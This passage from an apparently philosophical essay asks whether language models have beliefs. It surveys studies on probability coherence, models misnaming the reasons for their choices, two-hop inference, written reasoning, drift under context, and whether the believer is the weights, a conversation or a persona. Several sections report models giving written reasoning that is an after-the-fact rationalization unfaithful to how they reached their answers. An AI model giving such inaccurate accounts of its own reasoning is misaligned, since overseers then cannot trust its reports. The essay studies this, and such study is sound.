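Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgments depart from the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. This incoherence is a weak reason to deny that models have beliefs, because a person whose probabilities don't add up still has opinions and acts on them.

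### Can a model name what moved it?

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested whether models can identify the reasons for their own choices. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how reliably patients take the drug). Neither drug was better in every respect. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most. Other sets concerned public policies and software.

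The experimenters used 400 problems in each set to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, then used these weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems. They predicted 80.4% of the choices correctly. But the model named the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice only 61.0% of the time.

Some but not all of the mismatches were near ties between two attributes. In 314 cases where the named attribute differed from the inferred one, the experimenters removed each attribute from the prompt in turn. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named one. Still, the models did not name attributes at random. When the experimenters replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

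Freedman and Toni call the result "superficial belief", meaning a stable pattern in a model's choices that the model can only partly report. The hidden weights seem closer to priorities than to beliefs about facts, because the prompt states every fact about the two drugs. The men in Hess's study also misjudged what had influenced them, but most had not noticed the pupils at all. The models can read the safety rating in the prompt, but they don't reliably identify its effect on their choice.

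### Do these findings conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from asking different questions. The table shows how each test applies to the model that gave a probability of 60% but declined the two-to-one bet.

| Study | Question about the declined bet | When the model would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Does the bet pay, given the stated 60%? | Never, because accepting was the better choice |
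| Smolin and Wilder | Could we predict the refusal from its other answers? | If it regularly declines such bets at this degree of belief |
| Yamin and colleagues | Does the refusal carry information that the 60% leaves out? | If events it declines to bet on happen as often as others it puts at 60% |
| Freedman and Toni | Does it know why it declined? | If the reason it names is the one that moved it |

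A model can therefore fail the first test and pass the second. The second seems more relevant to whether the model has a belief, because the first also requires it to try to earn points, understand odds and tolerate risk. But the first matters to anyone who relies on a model to act on its stated confidence.

The papers differ on how much capability helps. Smolin and Wilder found a fairly steady improvement from weak models to strong ones, while Pal and colleagues found only a moderate connection between a model's consistency and its performance on the task. The two papers have no models in common, and Smolin and Wilder's strongest are newer, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tests.

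### Cases in the prompt and facts in the weights

Most of these beliefs concern something the prompt describes. The model reads the patient's age and medical history, forms a judgment and uses it in several decisions. It also needs stored knowledge, such as how age affects the risk of kidney disease, but the experiments don't isolate a stored fact and test where else the model can use it. The 16 questions are also closely related, since they all depend on how likely one thing is. Stich required a belief to combine with almost any other, but a judgment about one patient's kidneys could pass Smolin and Wilder's test even if it combined with far fewer.

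The trivia experiment comes closer, because the answers had to come from the model's weights. But it tested whether a model's confidence in an answer affected its decision to search for that same answer, so a model could pass without connecting the fact to anything else it knew.

One could adapt Smolin and Wilder's method to stored facts. An experimenter would choose facts that a model is sure of to varying degrees, such as the capitals of various countries, and infer *z* for each from direct questions and bets. The experimenter would then use *z* to predict decisions that depend on the fact without mentioning it, such as where to book a hotel for a customer who wants to stay in the capital of a certain novelist's country. The model would also have to pass a premise check showing that it knows which country the novelist is from. If *z* predicted the bets but not the bookings, the model would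 have a coherent degree of confidence in a fact that it still didn't use in inference.

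## Does reasoning written out in text count as the model's own inference?

A model that books the wrong hotel for the customer who wants to stay in the capital of a novelist's home country might book the right one if it could first write down where the novelist came from. Models taught about the invented couples scored at chance without written reasoning, but scored well with it. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise answered nearly all of Redwood Research's combined questions correctly when it could reason in writing, but did far worse when answering directly. Almost all the facts behind those questions are available to it as premises if written reasoning counts as the model's own inference; otherwise, many of them look isolated.

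### The case for counting it

Stich defined integration by the inferences a belief could take part in, and he set no limit on how long an inference may take. Someone who needs ten minutes and a sheet of paper to work out that a tax bill is wrong has still inferred it from what they know about their income. If inferences had to happen all at once and without aids, many human inferences would not count. Neither would much of what models do best, including the extended reasoning behind new mathematical proofs. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026), for example, used such reasoning to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

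Direct answering is also an odd standard for comparing models with people. A person asked for the capital of Dostoyevsky's country probably thinks "Russia" before saying "Moscow". When a model writes "Russia" first, that written step comes before the answer and helps produce it, just as the person's silent thought does.

### The case against

Once a model has written "Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia", that sentence becomes part of the text it reads, and the rest of the task resembles the in-prompt control. Models can pass that control even when they can't combine the same facts from their weights. So a correct answer reached through written reasoning may show only that the model can recite a fact and reason from text in its context.

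If Stich's linguistics student owned a device that printed the rules stored in her language system, she could read *r* on the printout and conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. She would be reasoning from a belief she got from the printout, and the stored rule would be as isolated as before.

Stich's remarks about Hess's men support this reading. Asking the men about the pupils would lead them to form a new belief, and writing might likewise lead a model to form one. A state in the weights produces a sentence, the model reads it, and the new state that results, which may be a belief, takes part in the inference.

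Stich also says that the visual system's record of binocular disparity can lead *directly* only to a narrow range of beliefs. Indirectly, the record can lead to almost any belief, because it produces a belief about depth that can combine with any other. If indirect routes counted, subdoxastic states would pass the test too. The absence of a time limit is therefore not enough to show that a stored fact is integrated. Anyone who counts written reasoning as the model's own inference also has to explain why the written sentence isn't a separate state between the stored fact and the conclusion.

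### Bringing a fact to mind

The defender can answer that people's beliefs have to come to mind as well. A model may bring a stored fact to mind by writing a sentence, much as the woman in Stich's example brings her mother's maiden name to mind when someone asks for it.

Using the comparison with Hess's men to show that writing creates a new belief in the model would be circular. Stich says that the men form a new belief, while the woman does not, because the men's state recording pupil size is inferentially isolated. A critic who says that the model also forms a new belief needs separate evidence that its stored fact is isolated, which is the point in dispute.

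The answer may depend on how much of the information passed between steps is carried by the text. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that this leaves out most of what passes between steps. As a model processes each token, its attention layers store results that later steps can retrieve. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B can retrieve these results through 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

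Some of this information isn't written anywhere. When Claude had to find a rhyme for "grab it", a feature for the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line that ended with it. Beckmann and Butlin also tested a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged and altered only the stored internal states from Qwen's own earlier turns. When asked who it was, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten with the original states, and a "language model" every time with the altered ones.

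So a model doesn't reason from its text alone. But in the two-hop failures, the text seems to supply the bridge entity's name in a form that the next lookup can use, which the internal states lack. The experiments with looped networks suggested that reading the name back as an ordinary word puts it in that form.

Writing may also help a model hold on to a thought. In a game from *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model sees a set of numbers, silently picks one and answers questions from a player trying to guess it. Models often failed to stick to a number they had not announced, whereas a person can usually remember a number without saying it.

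The model therefore relies partly on the text, but this seems a poor reason to deny that the inference is its own. Someone calculating their tax on paper relies partly on the paper too, and we don't credit the paper with the conclusion. How the right fact got onto the page matters more.

### Does the model bring up the fact unprompted?

Hess's men needed someone else to mention the pupils. The woman would think of her mother's maiden name without being asked for it, for example if she met a stranger with the same surname and wondered whether they were related. This suggests testing whether a model that can write text of any length brings up the relevant fact when the question doesn't mention it.

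Two-hop questions are badly suited to testing whether a model's written reasoning is its own inference, because their wording specifies which facts to look up. For example, "the capital of the country Dostoyevsky was a citizen of" already lays out the two steps, finding his country and then its capital. A model that writes out these steps has shown less inference of its own than one that works out for itself which fact it needs.

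A better question for a model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F would be whether a cake shop should buy oven gloves rated to 400°F. If the model writes that cakes bake at 450°F, so the gloves won't do, it has found the premise without help. If it recommends the gloves, the experimenter could ask what temperature cakes bake at and then repeat the question about the gloves. A model that rejects the gloves only after this hint resembles Hess's men.

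The test also needs questions to which the fact is irrelevant, since finetuned models sometimes mention an implanted fact anyway. A model that mentions the temperature in its answers to 30 of 50 relevant questions and 25 of 50 irrelevant ones has mostly learned to mention it whether or not it is relevant. The relevant questions should also cover many subjects, because a system can produce beliefs unprompted about one subject and little else, as the visual system does with depth.

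Some existing results come close to this test. Slocum and colleagues asked finetuned models about the causal implications of implanted facts without mentioning the facts themselves. The models used most of the facts, though the training documents may have stated some of the answers. For ordinary knowledge, the best evidence is the sample of errors that Gemini 3 Flash made while reasoning in writing. It sometimes failed to recognize what knowledge a question required, but more often it recognized this and applied the knowledge wrongly.

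### When the written steps are not the real ones

A reasoning step that a model writes out may not affect its answer. *Beg to Differ* (2025) cites studies in controlled and real-world settings which found that models' written reasoning often differs from the process that produced the answer and can be a rationalization after the fact. A model might write that Dostoyevsky was Russian and then answer "Moscow" only because the names "Dostoyevsky" and "Moscow" often appear together.

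An experimenter can check whether the model uses a sentence it wrote by changing that sentence to "Dostoyevsky was a citizen of France" and letting the model continue. If it now answers "Paris", it was using the sentence. If it still answers "Moscow", it may have ignored the sentence or detected the mistake. Unfaithful written reasoning isn't always evidence against integration, since the model may have made a sound inference inside the network and written down a different one.

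### Judgments that shift as the text grows

Written reasoning can also change a model's judgment instead of revealing it. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's belief stays consistent as its text gets longer. Earlier tests used questions with one right answer, so they measured problem-solving ability along with consistency. Tsujimura and colleagues therefore designed multiple-choice questions on which any option the model chose would be correct.

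Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also led to more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that keeping a steady belief and producing text that looks consistent are not necessarily linked. Written reasoning that looks consistent is therefore weak evidence that it comes from a single belief.

*From Drift to Coherence* examined a simpler case, in which a model answers the same multiple-choice question again and again. The model's own answers give it no new evidence, so its probability for an option should not move in a predictable direction. If *p*ₙ is that probability after *n* answers, then

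E[*p*ₙ₊₁ | the answers so far] = *p*ₙ,

which means that the expected next value is the current one. The models broke this rule early on, when their probabilities drifted, but settled down after enough repetitions. It isn't obvious whether the first probability or the settled one better represents what the model believed at the start.

Text from elsewhere can have larger effects. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on more than a quarter of political questions after reading 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), interfering material in the prompt cut models' accuracy from 100% to 33.8% on facts they had answered with perfect consistency. Models can also err in the other direction, and *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on "contextual inertia",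 in which a model sticks to what it has already written despite later evidence against it.

### Who would the believer be?

If a model's judgments depend this much on the conversation, it is unclear whether they belong to the model. The branching test raised the same problem, because two copies of a model could reach different degrees of belief about the same patient.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the idea that we talk to the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects the hardware, because servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive parts of the same conversation.

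Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) reach a similar view from interpretationism. In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein says that each conversation with a model is its own agent with its own beliefs and desires. He compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology includes them. Beliefs likewise exist if the best theory of behavior includes them, whether or not there are structured representations inside. Goldstein and Lederman apply this view of conversations as agents in *Claude's Right to Die?* (2025), where they argue that Claude's ending a distressing chat could be akin to unintended suicide.

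Beckmann and Butlin also consider the conversation a strong candidate for the believer, but only while a single model is running it. They add two candidates based on personas, meaning stable characters that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant. On one view, the believer is a persona within one conversation, so changing the persona changes the believer. On the other, the believer is the machinery in the model that produces a persona wherever that persona appears. That believer could accept a claim in one conversation and reject it in another if users had told it different things.

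The table shows what each choice implies for a fact that a model can combine with others only in writing.

| Believer | Inferences that belong to it | Is the fact integrated? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | None that leave it with a new belief | No |
| One conversation | All those made before the conversation ends | Yes, if the model brings up the fact itself in varied inferences |
| A persona in one conversation | Those made while that persona is active | For some personas, perhaps not for others |
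| A persona across conversations | Those made wherever that persona appears | Yes, if its uses in different conversations are varied enough |

The entry for the weights follows because a conversation doesn't change them. Whatever the model concludes during it, in writing or directly, the weights gain no new belief, so by Stich's criterion none of the facts stored in them could count as integrated. That seems to be a reason to attribute beliefs to something other than the weights, though a dispositionalist could say that the weights already believe whatever they would readily lead the model to conclude.

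Personas matter because a model can make a claim in one role without relying on it elsewhere. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) followed up such claims with questions whose answers should depend on whether the model believed them. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the study found that convincingly playing a historical figure left the model's representations of truth largely intact, whereas finetuning a model to be broadly malicious changed both those representations and its later reasoning. A claim made while playing Darwin may therefore be isolated from the model's other reasoning, while a malicious persona may use its claims as premises in much of what it says.

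Chalmers disagrees with Beckmann and Butlin about conversations in which one model takes over from another. Suppose the first model writes that Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia, and the second continues that the capital of his country is therefore Moscow. On Chalmers's view, a single believer has drawn the conclusion. Beckmann and Butlin point out that the second model has to reprocess the whole text with its own weights, which replaces the first model's internal states. They would see two minds, the second of which has in effect taken its premise from the first's testimony.

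What counts as the believer also affects how to run the tests. Experimenters usually check the single facts and ask the combined question in separate conversations, which on Chalmers's view means asking two different believers. This shortcut is reasonable because both start from the same weights, but it can mislead if a conversation changes what the model will accept. Asking for the facts first in the same conversation would put them in the text and spoil the test. To use one conversation, the experimenter could ask the combined question first and check the single facts afterwards.
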